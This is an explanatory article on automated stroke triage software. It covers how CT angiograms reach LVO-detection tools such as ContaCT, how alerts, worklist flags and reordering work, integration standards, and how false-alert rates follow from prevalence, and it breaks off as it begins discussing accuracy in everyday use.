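# Automatic triage of suspected stroke scans: triggering, secure messaging and the question of autonomy

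## Stroke imaging and the systems that carry it

Stroke triage software analyses brain scans within minutes of their being taken and alerts clinicians to those that may show a stroke needing urgent treatment. It starts automatically, before any radiologist has looked at the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product in February 2018. The software's effect depends on who at the hospital would otherwise look at the scan, in what order, and how the news would reach the person who can treat the patient.

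### Blocked arteries and bleeding

A stroke is a sudden loss of brain function caused by a failure of the brain's blood supply. In an ischemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery, and the tissue beyond the clot runs out of oxygen. In a hemorrhagic stroke, a vessel bursts and blood escapes into or around the brain. Ischemic strokes make up more than 80% of all strokes in the United States and more than 60% worldwide, according to the *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the current guidance of the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association. The two kinds can look identical at the bedside, but a drug that dissolves clots can make a bleed much worse, so doctors have to scan the patient before giving one.

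A large vessel occlusion (LVO) is a blockage of one of the brain's large arteries. It causes severe strokes, and doctors can often treat it by thrombectomy, removing the clot through a catheter usually inserted at the groin. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) describes thrombectomy as a standard treatment for LVO, based on numerous randomised trials. The number needed to treat is as low as three, meaning that one in every three patients treated does better than they would have without the procedure. Prabhakaran and colleagues rank it among the most effective treatments in medicine. The other main treatment is a clot-dissolving drug, alteplase or tenecteplase, which doctors normally give within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms.

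Both treatments become less effective with delay. For thrombectomy, the main evidence is a pooled analysis of five randomised trials in which most patients were treated within six hours. The longer the time from first symptoms to arterial puncture, the lower the odds of less disability at 90 days. Time had much less effect in trials that enrolled patients up to 24 hours after onset. However, those trials used advanced imaging to select a fairly uniform group of patients and kept no detailed record of the people they screened and excluded, so they provide little evidence about how many patients stopped being treatable while they waited.

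Clinicians sum this up as "time is brain". Arun Talkad, who directs stroke care at the Illinois hospital group OSF HealthCare, puts the loss at 1.9 million brain cells a minute in NPR Illinois' *OSF expands AI use to assess strokes* (2026). Hospitals measure their share of the delay as door-to-groin time, the minutes from a patient's arrival to the start of thrombectomy.

Upper estimates, however, put the share of acute stroke patients eligible for thrombectomy at only 10 to 15%. The share is lower among everyone scanned for a suspected stroke, because some of them turn out to have had a seizure or a migraine. LVOs are therefore uncommon in the scans that a detection system searches.

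### One patient, without the software

Suppose a 70-year-old man loses the use of his right arm and cannot find his words. An ambulance takes him to a community hospital that has a CT scanner but nobody who performs thrombectomy.

The emergency physician sees the patient first and decides whether a stroke is likely. If so, the physician calls the stroke team, orders the scans and manages the patient's breathing and blood pressure. Someone on the team scores the patient's deficits on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale, a standard bedside examination in which a higher score means a worse stroke.

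The next step is a plain CT, taken without dye, chiefly to exclude bleeding. Prabhakaran and colleagues want hospitals to organise themselves to do this scan as fast as possible, for example within 25 minutes of arrival, which various kinds of hospital have managed. If the scan shows no bleeding and the patient qualifies, the team starts the clot-dissolving drug at once. The guideline advises against delaying the drug for further imaging.

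The plain CT often cannot show whether a large artery is blocked. To check, the technologist injects contrast dye into a vein and takes a CT angiogram (CTA), which shows the arteries. An LVO typically appears as an artery that ends abruptly. When doctors suspect an LVO, the guideline also recommends doing the CTA without waiting for a blood test of kidney function.

The images then join a queue with scans from other departments. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, works through the queue. Hospitals usually mark stroke scans as urgent, and in a large centre a radiologist may read them as they appear on the scanner's screen. At night, a small hospital may rely on a teleradiologist in another city who covers several sites at once. The radiologist decides whether the images show a bleed, an LVO, some other problem or nothing abnormal, writes the formal report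 and passes on any urgent finding by phone.

The call goes to a neurologist, who checks whether the patient's symptoms match the blocked artery on the scan and when he was last well. The neurologist then decides whether to give the drug and whether to refer him for thrombectomy, or advises the emergency physician on both decisions. Hospitals without a neurologist consult one over a video link, an arrangement known as telestroke.

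In practice, neurologists often open the images themselves without waiting for the radiologist, as NPR Illinois reported of OSF. In telestroke trials that Prabhakaran and colleagues cite, stroke neurologists checking CT scans for reasons to withhold the clot-dissolving drug agreed with a blinded expert committee 95.4% of the time. That figure does not measure how well neurologists find an LVO on a CTA.

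The neurointerventional specialist, who performs the thrombectomy, makes the final decision. An LVO on the scan is necessary but not sufficient. For patients in the first six hours, the guideline's strongest recommendation covers those with a blockage in the internal carotid artery or the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, a stroke-scale score of at least 6, little or no prior disability, and early damage on the scan within a set limit. The specialist has to weigh all of this, usually by phone and from images taken elsewhere.

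Our patient now needs a transfer, which can take longer than everything before it. Transfer times above 120 minutes are common in acute stroke, and delays are associated with worse outcomes among patients who have thrombectomy. Transferring the wrong patient moves a sick person away from family and takes up a bed in the referral centre. Long distances can make both problems much worse. Alaska has five neurointerventional specialists, and patients in remote areas may need several hours to reach one, according to the University of Cincinnati's *How artificial intelligence is offering new hope for stroke patients in Alaska*.

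Triage software affects only one part of this route, the interval between the end of the scan and when a specialist learns of it. It doesn't change how soon the patient calls an ambulance or how far away the helicopter is. The time it can save depends on how long that interval was before the software was introduced, which varies widely between hospitals.

### The computer systems behind the scan

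A hospital's scans travel through several systems, often from different suppliers.

DICOM is the standard format and protocol for medical images, and it lets a machine from one maker send images to software from another. A DICOM file contains the image along with details such as the patient's identity and the type of scan.

The picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores the scans and displays them. When a radiologist or neurologist opens a CTA on a hospital workstation, the images come from the PACS.

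The radiology information system (RIS) manages imaging orders, the status of each examination, reading lists and finished reports. The worklist is the ordered list of scans waiting for a radiologist to read. Depending on the hospital, the radiologist sees it in the RIS, in the PACS or in a separate program that draws on both. Anyone who wants software to mark or move a scan in the worklist must first find out which system controls the order.

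Secure messaging means sending patient information to identified staff over a protected channel instead of through ordinary text messages or a chain of phone calls. Stroke teams usually use a phone app that carries both the message and a preview of the scan. MUSC Health, a South Carolina hospital group, has put such an app on the phones of all its team members (*RapidAI visualization app connects neurologists and team members for fast communication*).

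A preview on a phone may not be good enough for a diagnosis. According to the FDA's decision summary for ContaCT, which it authorised in 2018, the app shows compressed images for information only (transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics as *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*). The specialist who receives a message must still open the full images on a diagnostic viewer and speak with the treating physician before making any decision about care.

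### True and false alerts

An alert is a message the software sends to a clinician about a suspected case. Both an alert and the absence of one can be right or wrong. The table uses invented round numbers for 100 CTAs, ten of which show an LVO.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| LVO present (10 scans) | 9 true positives | 1 false negative |
| No LVO (90 scans) | 9 false positives | 81 true negatives |

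Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other scans that it leaves unflagged, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true cases. Nine of the 18 alerts in the table are true, so the PPV is 50%.

The PPV reflects what a clinician sees on her phone, which is 18 messages, half of them wrong, and none of the 81 scans that the software correctly passed over. The PPV also changes with the mix of patients. If only five scans in a hundred showed an LVO, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 32%. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a supplier's sensitivity and specificity alone how often its staff will receive a false alert.

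The ContaCT summary also describes what should happen after each of the four possible results. After a true positive, the specialist joins the case sooner. After a false positive, the specialist looks at the images, dismisses them and loses a little time, with no effect on the patient. After a false negative, the software sends no message, and the radiologist finds the LVO in the ordinary way. A true negative changes nothing. By this account, the software can help with little risk of harm, because radiologists read every scan as before.

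The account holds only if people behave the same with the software as without it, and the FDA has pointed to ways it could fail. *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the FDA order that created the legal category for these products, lists as one risk that an alert for one patient may delay the reading of another patient's scan. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter warning health care providers about the software, came after reports from everyday use suggested that some providers did not know what it was for. The letter reminded them that a scan without a flag may still contain an LVO, and that some products do not cover all of the brain's arteries.

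### What triage software adds

Triage software automatically receives a copy of the scan, searches it for signs of an LVO or a bleed and, if it finds them, acts before the radiologist's report exists. Some products send an alert. Others place a flag, which marks the scan in the worklist without changing the order, or use automatic reordering, which moves the scan up the list without a person's approval. In August, OSF HealthCare (2026) announced that it would extend RapidAI, a commercial platform already in use at some of its sites, to all 18 of its hospitals. The group treated about 2,000 strokes last year, more than half of them at a single hospital in Peoria, and its smaller hospitals may have no neurologist on site. Talkad said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Timely Access to Neuroimaging* (2026) that getting scans from remote hospitals in time had been a significant challenge. He told NPR Illinois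 that the results may now reach his phone while the patient is still on the way back from the scanner. He also said that the expansion roughly doubles the number of scans the group's neurologists must review, and that OSF may eventually have to hire more of them. OSF HealthCare says that treatment times improved at the first sites, but its announcement, made jointly with the vendor, gives no figures.

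Experts disagree about how to classify stroke triage software. The FDA's summary calls ContaCT a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". Under the FDA definition, software in this category notifies a designated list of clinicians that a scan is ready for review. It does not point to a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. Medical informatics researchers who studied how machine-learning devices divide work with clinicians placed stroke triage software in their most autonomous class, among devices that supply the decision themselves. Both descriptions cover the same sequence of events, but the FDA is considering the diagnosis, which doctors still make, while the researchers are considering the triage, the choice of whose scan a specialist should look at first. No clinician has to approve that choice before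 the software sends the alert.

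## Setting up the route from scanner to physician

Viz.ai's ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in 2018, has three components. Forwarding software copies scans from the hospital's systems, analysis software on a server searches the copies for an LVO, and a phone app delivers the message with a preview of the images. The hospital configures the forwarding and authorises the app's users, but it has no control over the analysis algorithm. Most of the installation work therefore goes into setting up the forwarding and the app, which have to fit scanners, duty rosters and phones that differ between hospitals.

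### Copying the right images

A CT examination produces a study, which contains several series. Each series is a set of images from one pass of the scanner or one reconstruction of that pass. A stroke study may include a plain CT, a CTA in thin slices, the same CTA reconstructed in thicker slices or from another angle, and a perfusion scan, which shows how much blood reaches each part of the brain. ContaCT checks for LVOs only in thin, horizontal CTA slices.

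The forwarding software can get its copies of the images from the scanner, the PACS or a DICOM router, a program that forwards images according to rules. The rules use the DICOM data attached to the images, such as the scan type, body part and series description (a short text label that usually comes from the scanner's protocol). The original study still goes to the PACS.

A rule for forwarding scans can be so narrow that it misses some, or so wide that it sends images the software cannot use. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* describes a health system that evaluates more than 6,000 suspected strokes a year and ties forwarding to its stroke protocol. Patients who arrive within 24 hours with signs of damage to the brain's outer layer, such as loss of speech, have a plain CT, a CTA and a perfusion scan, and the CTA goes to Viz.ai. The arrangement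 is simple but depends on somebody suspecting a stroke. If staff scan a confused patient under a different protocol, the images may never reach the software.

Labels can also be wrong. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which tested another LVO product, CINA, started with 406 supposed CTAs and excluded 28. Eleven were not CTAs, nine had too little contrast or none, and the rest had problems such as movement, metal or an incomplete view of the head.

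A scan can match the rule and still not reach the software. In *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke*, the program e-CTA failed to process 123 of 668 scans at the first attempt. The upload failed for 107 scans, processing stopped for 14, and the image analysis itself failed for only two. This was a research test, and a permanent hospital connection may be more reliable. Even so, anyone judging an installation should count the scans the software received as well as the alerts it sent.

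### Starting the analysis

The RIS provides the order, the exam status and the reading list. The order records why the physician wanted the scan and how urgently. The result appears in the reading list if the hospital uses flags or automatic reordering.

A hospital can start the analysis when images arrive or when the technologist marks the exam as complete in the RIS. Starting on arrival is faster because nobody has to press a button. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes this approach for brain bleeds at one emergency department, which sent all relevant CT studies to Aidoc's software with no manual trigger. The hospital declared the system ready for clinical use only after connecting every CT scanner and every radiologist's workstation. The rollout ran from February to September 2018.

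The drawback of using arrival as the trigger is that images come in piece by piece. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that publishes guides, or "profiles", for connecting hospital systems, cautions in *Prioritization Of Worklists for Reporting (POWR)* (2023) that the presence of some images does not mean the scan is over, since the technologist may still be acquiring more. Software that starts too early works on an incomplete series. A common remedy is to wait until no new image has arrived for a set period, which adds a short delay.

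The arrival of images also does not show what the patient needs. IHE's *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020) describes notice of available images as insufficient, by itself, for choosing an analysis. This matters little for a server that runs one LVO algorithm on stroke CTAs, but a platform with dozens of algorithms may need the order from the RIS to choose among them.

The alternative is to wait for the exam's status to change. When the technologist marks the exam as complete, the RIS sends a message that starts the analysis. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends this for hospitals in the United Kingdom in *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), with a deliberate delay because the message can arrive before the images.

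Waiting for the technologist to mark the exam complete makes it more likely that the software receives the whole study, but the technologist may be busy moving a stroke patient off the scanner table. If the technologist forgets, some systems mark the exam complete automatically after a timeout. IHE gives four hours as an example, which is far too late for a stroke alert. IHE also notes that the "completed" status code means the end of the scan in some systems and a finished report in others. Triage software that acted on the second meaning would start after the radiologist had read the scan.

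For stroke, then, the arrival of images is the better trigger, provided the software waits for a complete series. The status message is still useful as a check. If the RIS lists a CTA as complete but the triage software has no record of it, the scan went astray.

Hospitals also have to decide whether the radiologist should wait for the software. In the College's 2021 design, every study goes to the analysis platform before it reaches the PACS, and the RIS moves the exam to the reading list only when the platform signals that it has finished. This is meant to prevent radiologists from reporting a scan before the software's findings are available. The delay makes sense for software that supplies measurements or marks for the radiologist to use. In stroke triage, however, it slows the scans that the software is meant to speed up, and a platform failure could block the whole queue. The College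 therefore requires a way to send images straight to the PACS if the platform crashes or falls behind.

IHE, by contrast, sees no reason for a radiologist who is free to read a scan to wait for the triage result, because the result could only have moved the scan up the list. This is the better rule for stroke. It also matches ContaCT's design, in which the software works on a copy of the scan. A breakdown therefore doesn't affect the radiologist's queue, but it is easy to miss.

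### How ContaCT analyses a scan

According to the FDA's decision summary, as Innolitics transcribed it, the server first assembles the incoming files and picks out the CTA series. It checks that contrast is visible in the brain tissue and that the tissue contains no metal that can distort the image, such as a clip from an earlier aneurysm operation. The software then removes the skull from the image and aligns the brain to a standard position.

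The next step is segmentation, in which the software marks the parts of the image that belong to the large arteries. It measures how far the contrast-filled segments extend and compares the result with a fixed threshold of 60 mm. If *L* is the measured extent, the rule is:

*send an alert if L < 60 mm*

A clot stops the dye, so a blocked artery looks shorter than an open one. A measured length of 35 mm would produce an alert, and one of 80 mm would not. A clot far enough along the artery to leave 60 mm or more filled with dye would also produce no alert.

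The threshold also determines the balance between missed cases and false alerts. If Viz.ai had set it higher, more arteries would have fallen short of it, and the software would have found more LVOs but also raised more false alerts. The company tuned the threshold on training scans and kept it fixed for the later test it submitted to the FDA, in which the software found just under 88% of LVOs. Hospitals cannot adjust the threshold to get a different balance.

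Anything that makes an artery look shorter or fainter can mislead software that works from the visible contrast dye. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* gives likely reasons for the errors of RAPID LVO, a competing product that uses a different method based mainly on vessel density. Of its 32 false positives, 15 came from unusually narrow or wide arteries, six from badly timed contrast and three from errors in processing bone. The hospital can improve the contrast timing because its technologists control the injection.

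ContaCT rejects some scans before it measures anything. In the company's test for the FDA, the reasons for excluding a series were:

- metal artefacts in the brain tissue
- slices in a direction other than horizontal
- missing slices
- slices in the wrong order, for example after a technologist had corrected them by hand
- slices thicker than 0.625 mm
- inconsistent spacing between pixels
- no visible contrast, because the scan missed the arrival of the dye
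- an incomplete skull

The software is also only for patients older than 22.

Some of these limits could exclude every scan a hospital produces. The hospital in *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, which used RAPID LVO, acquired its CTAs in slices 1 mm thick. Under the criteria of the 2018 test, ContaCT could not have analysed these scans unless the scanners also produced a thinner set. The FDA cleared a later version, Viz LVO, in 2022, so a buyer should compare the hospital's scan protocols with the labelling of the version on offer. It is best to do this before signing the contract, because changing a protocol affects every scanner and everyone who reads the images.

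The output is a single yes or no. The 2018 version gives the user no probability, measurement or position for the clot. In the 44 test cases with times compared in the FDA summary, the median interval from scan to notification was 5.6 minutes. Almost all of that was processing, and sending the message took seconds. Reported times for other systems are similar or shorter. e-CTA took a median of 125 seconds, excluding the upload. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a hospital platform for several algorithms that returned results in 2.8 minutes on average, and within five minutes 94.9% of the time.

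### Phone message, flag or automatic reordering

A phone message can reach the person who will treat the patient, wherever that person is. ContaCT sends its alerts to neurovascular specialists, such as vascular neurologists and neurointerventional specialists. In the app they can scroll through compressed copies of the plain CT and the CTA, adjust the brightness and zoom in. Stroke apps often add a group chat where the emergency physician, the neurologist and the neurointerventional specialist can discuss the same images.

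The message's main strength is that it bypasses the reading list, but the radiologist may not know that the specialist has received it. The hospital that used RAPID LVO avoided this problem by giving radiologists, stroke neurologists and neurointerventional specialists access to the results in both the PACS and a phone and web application. The hospital also ran the system for a month before its study began, to give staff time to adjust.

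A flag in the worklist interrupts nobody and lets the radiologist decide the reading order. It works only if the radiologist looks at the list, notices the flag and acts on it. The hospital's systems must also be able to display the flag, and many older ones cannot.

*Automated Notification System That Facilitates AI Triage on a Legacy PACS System* (Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia worked around this problem for brain bleeds. The program stores each result along with where the scan came from. It then checks a live record of which radiologists have logged in, where they are and what role they have. When a result is positive, a window opens on the most suitable workstation and a bell sounds. The radiologist can open the scan from the window or dismiss the alert. In nine months the system sent 347 alerts across 18 hospitals, or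 just over one a day in total. The designers hoped that sending each alert only to the right people would keep everyone else from tiring of alerts.

Automatic reordering does not depend on anyone noticing a mark. Thomas O'Neill and colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center compared it with two milder methods, using commercial software that looks for bleeding on plain head CTs. Stempniak's *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times* describes the three arrangements as a pop-up on a side monitor, a flag in the list, and a flag that also moved the scan up. The study's abstract, catalogued with the commentary *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021), reports that the pop-up and the simple flag had no effect on waiting time. With reordering, scans that the software marked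 as positive waited 12.02 minutes, against 15.45 minutes for negative ones, after allowing for how busy the queue was.

A gain of about three and a half minutes is modest, and the study was narrow. Stacy O'Connor and Manav Bhalla, radiologists at the Medical College of Wisconsin, noted that it covered only unenhanced CT, whereas many reading lists mix several kinds of scan. According to Health Imaging, it also left out scans done outside normal hours, when fewer people may be available to read them.

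Flags have worked better elsewhere. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, analysed 8,723 head CTs at the University of Chicago and found that radiologists opened flagged inpatient and outpatient scans sooner than unflagged ones, but found no significant difference for emergency scans. O'Neill's group also found that reordering helped most with routine orders, which start with a low priority. The largest effect was also in routine scans, at the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger. There, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, let an algorithm upgrade routine head CTs to urgent when it detected a bleed. It upgraded 94 of 347 scans, and radiologists reached those after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes for the rest.

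These studies dealt with bleeding on plain CT, so they are indirect evidence about LVOs. They suggest that reordering the radiology list is most useful when nobody suspected an emergency. Reordering has less to offer for a stroke CTA, which usually enters the list as urgent already, and the neurointerventional specialist does not normally work from that list. A phone message is therefore the most promising method for a suspected LVO, with a flag to keep the radiologist informed. Automatic reordering is better suited to unexpected bleeds, although it can delay readings for other patients, including the quick negative ones that keep an emergency department moving, as the American College of Radiology's *Prioritization of Exams* notes.

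In *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft of the second edition of its guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers to raise a scan's priority on the radiology worklist when software finds something critical before a radiologist has read it. The radiologist may then decide to issue a critical alert. This keeps an unchecked result from going straight to the treating team, but at a hospital where the radiologist is the bottleneck, it also gives up most of the time that a direct message could save.

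### Standards for connecting the systems

DICOM carries the images, and HL7, a family of standards for messages about patients, orders and results, carries most of the other information. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2021 scheme, the platform returns an HL7 message to the RIS with the name of the abnormality in one field and, for urgent findings, an alert code in another. The RIS must be able to store both so that radiologists can sort the reading list by them. Many older systems cannot do this, so a buyer should ask the RIS supplier to demonstrate it with a real message.

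The platform should also send a list of the abnormalities it looked for, with its sensitivity and specificity for each. A physician can then see, for example, that the platform checked an unflagged head CT for bleeding but not for a fracture.

Triage results need their own label because a poorly designed message could record a suspected bleed in the same way as a confirmed one. IHE's prioritisation profile gives triage results a separate code to prevent them from entering the medical record as findings. It also recommends showing or logging the factors that determined each scan's place in the list, so that staff can later find out why one scan was placed ahead of another. These factors can include earlier findings. If the team already knows about a patient's bleed from a morning scan, detecting it again in the afternoon may not justify moving the new scan up.

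IHE has written further profiles for the rest of the route. AI Workflow for Imaging divides the work among a system that requests an analysis, one that assigns it and one that carries it out. The requester can be the PACS, the RIS, a router or the scanner itself. Other systems can subscribe to changes in a task's status, so a worklist could show that an analysis is still running or has been cancelled. *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) covers the format and display of the results, and *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) covers the radiologist's judgement of them. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists these and four others for scheduling and reporting.

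Few hospitals can order a system that follows all of them. In February 2026 the IHE radiology committee kept the workflow profile in trial status with the comment "Need more experience". The results profile is further along; 13 vendors tested it between 2022 and 2025. In late 2024 the committee judged the prioritisation profile too new to promote. A hospital buying triage software now should expect some connections to be specific to one supplier and find out who will repair them when either side changes its software.

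The Royal College's draft reflects the same slow progress. In 2021 the College rejected secondary capture, which saves the software's marks as a permanent part of a new image. The draft accepts it for now but prefers formats that keep the marks separate so that the reader can switch them off. The choice of format matters less for software in the FDA's triage category, which does not mark a location in the original image. In the draft, the platform collects images from the PACS, whereas the 2021 version placed the platform before the PACS. The draft also prepares for FHIR, a newer HL7 standard that lets systems exchange data over web interfaces, and asks for formal training for PACS and RIS administrators. It calls for monitoring after installation because a software failure or a new version of the algorithm can change performance.

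### Finding silent failures

ContaCT sends no notification when it finds no LVO, so a negative result can look the same to the specialist as a rejected scan, a broken connection or a phone with a flat battery. The FDA summary lists missing and delayed results among the device's risks, but a missing result doesn't prompt staff to act, so someone has to look for it.

*State of the AI* shows how this can happen, using two algorithms that Mayo Clinic had developed for purposes other than stroke triage. One stopped receiving scans after the series descriptions changed, and the other after the technical architecture changed. Staff noticed because a weekly email and a control chart, a graph that shows when a count leaves its usual range, both showed zero runs.

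For stroke, a weekly check is too slow, and counting alerts is unreliable because a small hospital may go a week without an LVO. A day on which the hospital performed several stroke CTAs but the software analysed none is a much clearer warning than a week without alerts. A daily comparison of the RIS with the software's log would reveal such a day.

Delivery of results to the physician needs its own checks. Flanders and colleagues found that an up-to-date record of who was working where was essential, and hard to maintain in a large practice with many specialties. IHE left staff schedules out of its prioritisation profile because there was no common way to exchange them. Results can also go astray inside the hospital's network. IHE's workflow profile allows software that cannot reach the requested destination to store its result somewhere else, so a task can count as complete while the worklist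 shows nothing.

The checks below assume that the hospital has access to the software's logs, including records of rejected scans and delivery receipts. The hospital should make this access a condition of purchase.

| Failure | What staff see | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan never sent, for example after someone renames a protocol or installs a new scanner | No alert; the scan appears in the PACS as usual | Compare completed CTAs in the RIS with the software's log every day |
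| Wrong series sent, such as thick slices or a plain CT | Usually no alert | Review rejected series by scanner and protocol |
| Poor contrast | No alert if the software rejects the scan; possibly a false alert if it accepts it | Look for rejections or false alerts that cluster at one scanner or on one shift |
| Analysis server down or slow | No alert, or one that arrives after the radiologist's call | Compare the times of scan, result and message, using synchronised clocks |
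| Result stored in the wrong place | No flag, although the log shows a finished analysis | Match positive results with flags in the worklist |
| Phone off, on silent or without a signal | Nothing on the specialist's phone, although the log shows a sent message | Track acknowledgements and pass the alert to a second person after a few minutes |
| Outdated on-call list | Someone off duty receives the alert, and the specialist on duty does not | Compare recipients with the roster at each change of shift and send a test message |

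## Checking accuracy and the number of false alerts

A hospital can use a log to confirm that the software received a scan and returned a result, but not that the result was right. Its first evidence of accuracy is the supplier's own figures. FDA rules require the labelling of triage software to include a detailed summary of the performance test, with the makeup of the test set and the statistical uncertainty of the results. But a hospital's own scans can differ from the test scans in ways that change both the number of missed LVOs and the share of false alerts.

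### The study behind ContaCT's authorisation

Viz.ai tested the 2018 version of ContaCT on 300 CTAs from two US sites, about half of which showed an LVO. Neuroradiologists judged each scan, and an additional one settled any disagreement. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics transcribed, the software had a sensitivity of 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2 to 92.5%) and a specificity of 89.6% (83.7 to 93.9%).

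The company also compared how soon the specialist heard about an LVO with ContaCT and in ordinary care. For ordinary care, it measured the time from the end of the CTA to the radiologist's call or page, as recorded in the radiology report. Only 85 of the 300 reports contained that time, and 44 of those concerned LVOs that ContaCT had also found. In these 44 cases, the mean time was 58.7 minutes for ordinary care and 7.3 minutes for ContaCT. The software was faster in 42 of them, by between six minutes and almost three and a half hours. In the case least favourable to ContaCT, the radiologist's call came nearly 13 minutes before the alert.

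The comparison leaves out every LVO that the software missed. It also leaves out about two-thirds of those it found, because the reports gave no time for the call. Those cases may well have been different. For example, a neurologist who was already watching the images appear on the scanner's screen would not have needed a call. The FDA accepted that the selection might have introduced some bias but reasoned that a mean difference of 51.4 minutes was large enough to outweigh it. That is a fair argument that the software was faster, but it does not establish how much time another hospital would save. The review *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* describes a later analysis of 650 CTAs in which ordinary notification took a mean of 32 minutes.

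The accuracy figures leave out scans that Viz.ai excluded for technical faults, and the summary does not give the number of these scans. The even split between scans with and without an LVO made it easier to measure sensitivity and specificity with few scans, but it differs greatly from the mix in an emergency department.

Other suppliers tested their products in much the same way. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022) examined 45 FDA-authorised imaging products, 16 of them for triage of brain bleeds or LVOs. All 16 reached the market on standalone tests, in which the software analyses a set of scans and no clinician uses the result. The test sets averaged 415 scans, and the smallest had 198. Across all 45 products, only three suppliers collected their data prospectively, planning the test before they gathered the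 cases.

Haq, Derhab and colleagues (2024), in *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care*, reviewed 29 stroke triage products authorised up to September 2024. For LVOs on CTA, suppliers reported sensitivities of 87.8 to 97.9% and specificities of about 86 to 98%. Haq, who works at the company NeuroCareAI, and the co-authors describe this as close to a physician's accuracy. But each supplier used its own scans and its own definition of an LVO, so a buyer cannot rank the products by these numbers.

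### False alerts per thousand scans

The share of scans that show an LVO is called the prevalence. Together with sensitivity and specificity, it determines the PPV:

*PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

The table applies ContaCT's 2018 figures to 1,000 scans at three levels of prevalence. The last row uses the prevalence in the company's test.

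| Prevalence | Scans with an LVO | True alerts | Missed LVOs | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 26 | 4 | 101 | 21% |
| 10% | 100 | 88 | 12 | 94 | 48% |
| 50% | 500 | 439 | 61 | 52 | 89% |

The number of false alerts is nearly the same at 3% prevalence as at 10%, because most scans show no LVO in either case. The PPV is lower at 3% because there are fewer true alerts. A hospital that performs 1,000 stroke CTAs a year at 10% prevalence would get three or four alerts a week, about half of them false, which most teams could probably tolerate. A specialist on call for ten such hospitals would get five a day.

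Prevalence depends on whom the hospital scans. Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection*, collected figures from 87 groups of patients with suspected ischemic stroke. The median prevalence was 84% among patients whom stroke specialists considered sending straight to the thrombectomy suite, 35% among those with a high score on an ambulance checklist, and 19% among everyone with a suspected stroke in hospital. Using the published accuracy of eight commercial products, they estimated that at most 2.3% of alerts would be false in the specialist-selected group, compared with 17 to 54% in the unselected groups, depending on the product.

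Many hospitals should expect a prevalence below 19%, because they also perform CTAs on people whose symptoms only loosely suggest a stroke. Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius (2026), in *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion*, followed emergency CTAs across a region with ten hospitals. Of the 2,804 scans the software could analyse, 69 (about 2.5%) showed an LVO. The top row of the table is therefore realistic for a hospital that forwards every emergency head and neck CTA.

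Some false alerts point to a real abnormality. In the analysis of 650 CTAs, which used a later version of the Viz.ai software, arteries narrowed by long-standing disease caused 16 of the 31 false alerts. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review from June 2026, lists patient movement and calcified clots as other causes.

A hypothetical example shows how the threshold affects missed LVOs and false alerts. If Viz.ai had chosen a threshold that raised sensitivity to 95% but lowered specificity to 80%, the software would miss five LVOs instead of 12 in 1,000 scans at 10% prevalence, but send 180 false alerts instead of 94. There would be about 12 more false alerts for each additional LVO found, or more than 40 at 3% prevalence. At 10% prevalence, a threshold that gave 75% sensitivity and 96% specificity would reduce false alerts to 36, but the software would miss 25 LVOs.

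The best threshold depends on how soon a radiologist will read a scan that the software has missed. A hospital where a radiologist reads every stroke CTA within ten minutes can tolerate more misses than one that waits an hour for a teleradiologist, but both must use the same threshold if the supplier doesn't let them change it. Some products give a score instead. JLK-LVO was tested on 796 stroke patients in *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package*, and its developers sorted its scores into four bands from "unlikely" to "suggestive". They chose wide bands because too few patients scored between 20 and 60 to give a reliable probability for each score. If the supplier's authorisation allows it, a hospital could send a phone message for scans in the top band and use a flag for those in the next band down.

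### Accuracy in everyday use

Studies in working hospitals report results by artery. The internal carotid artery (ICA) carries blood through the neck into the skull, where it divides. Its largest branch is the middle cerebral artery. Doctors call the first segment of this artery M1, the branches after it M2, and the smaller ones further out M3. The vertebral and basilar arteries supply the back of the brain and the brainstem.

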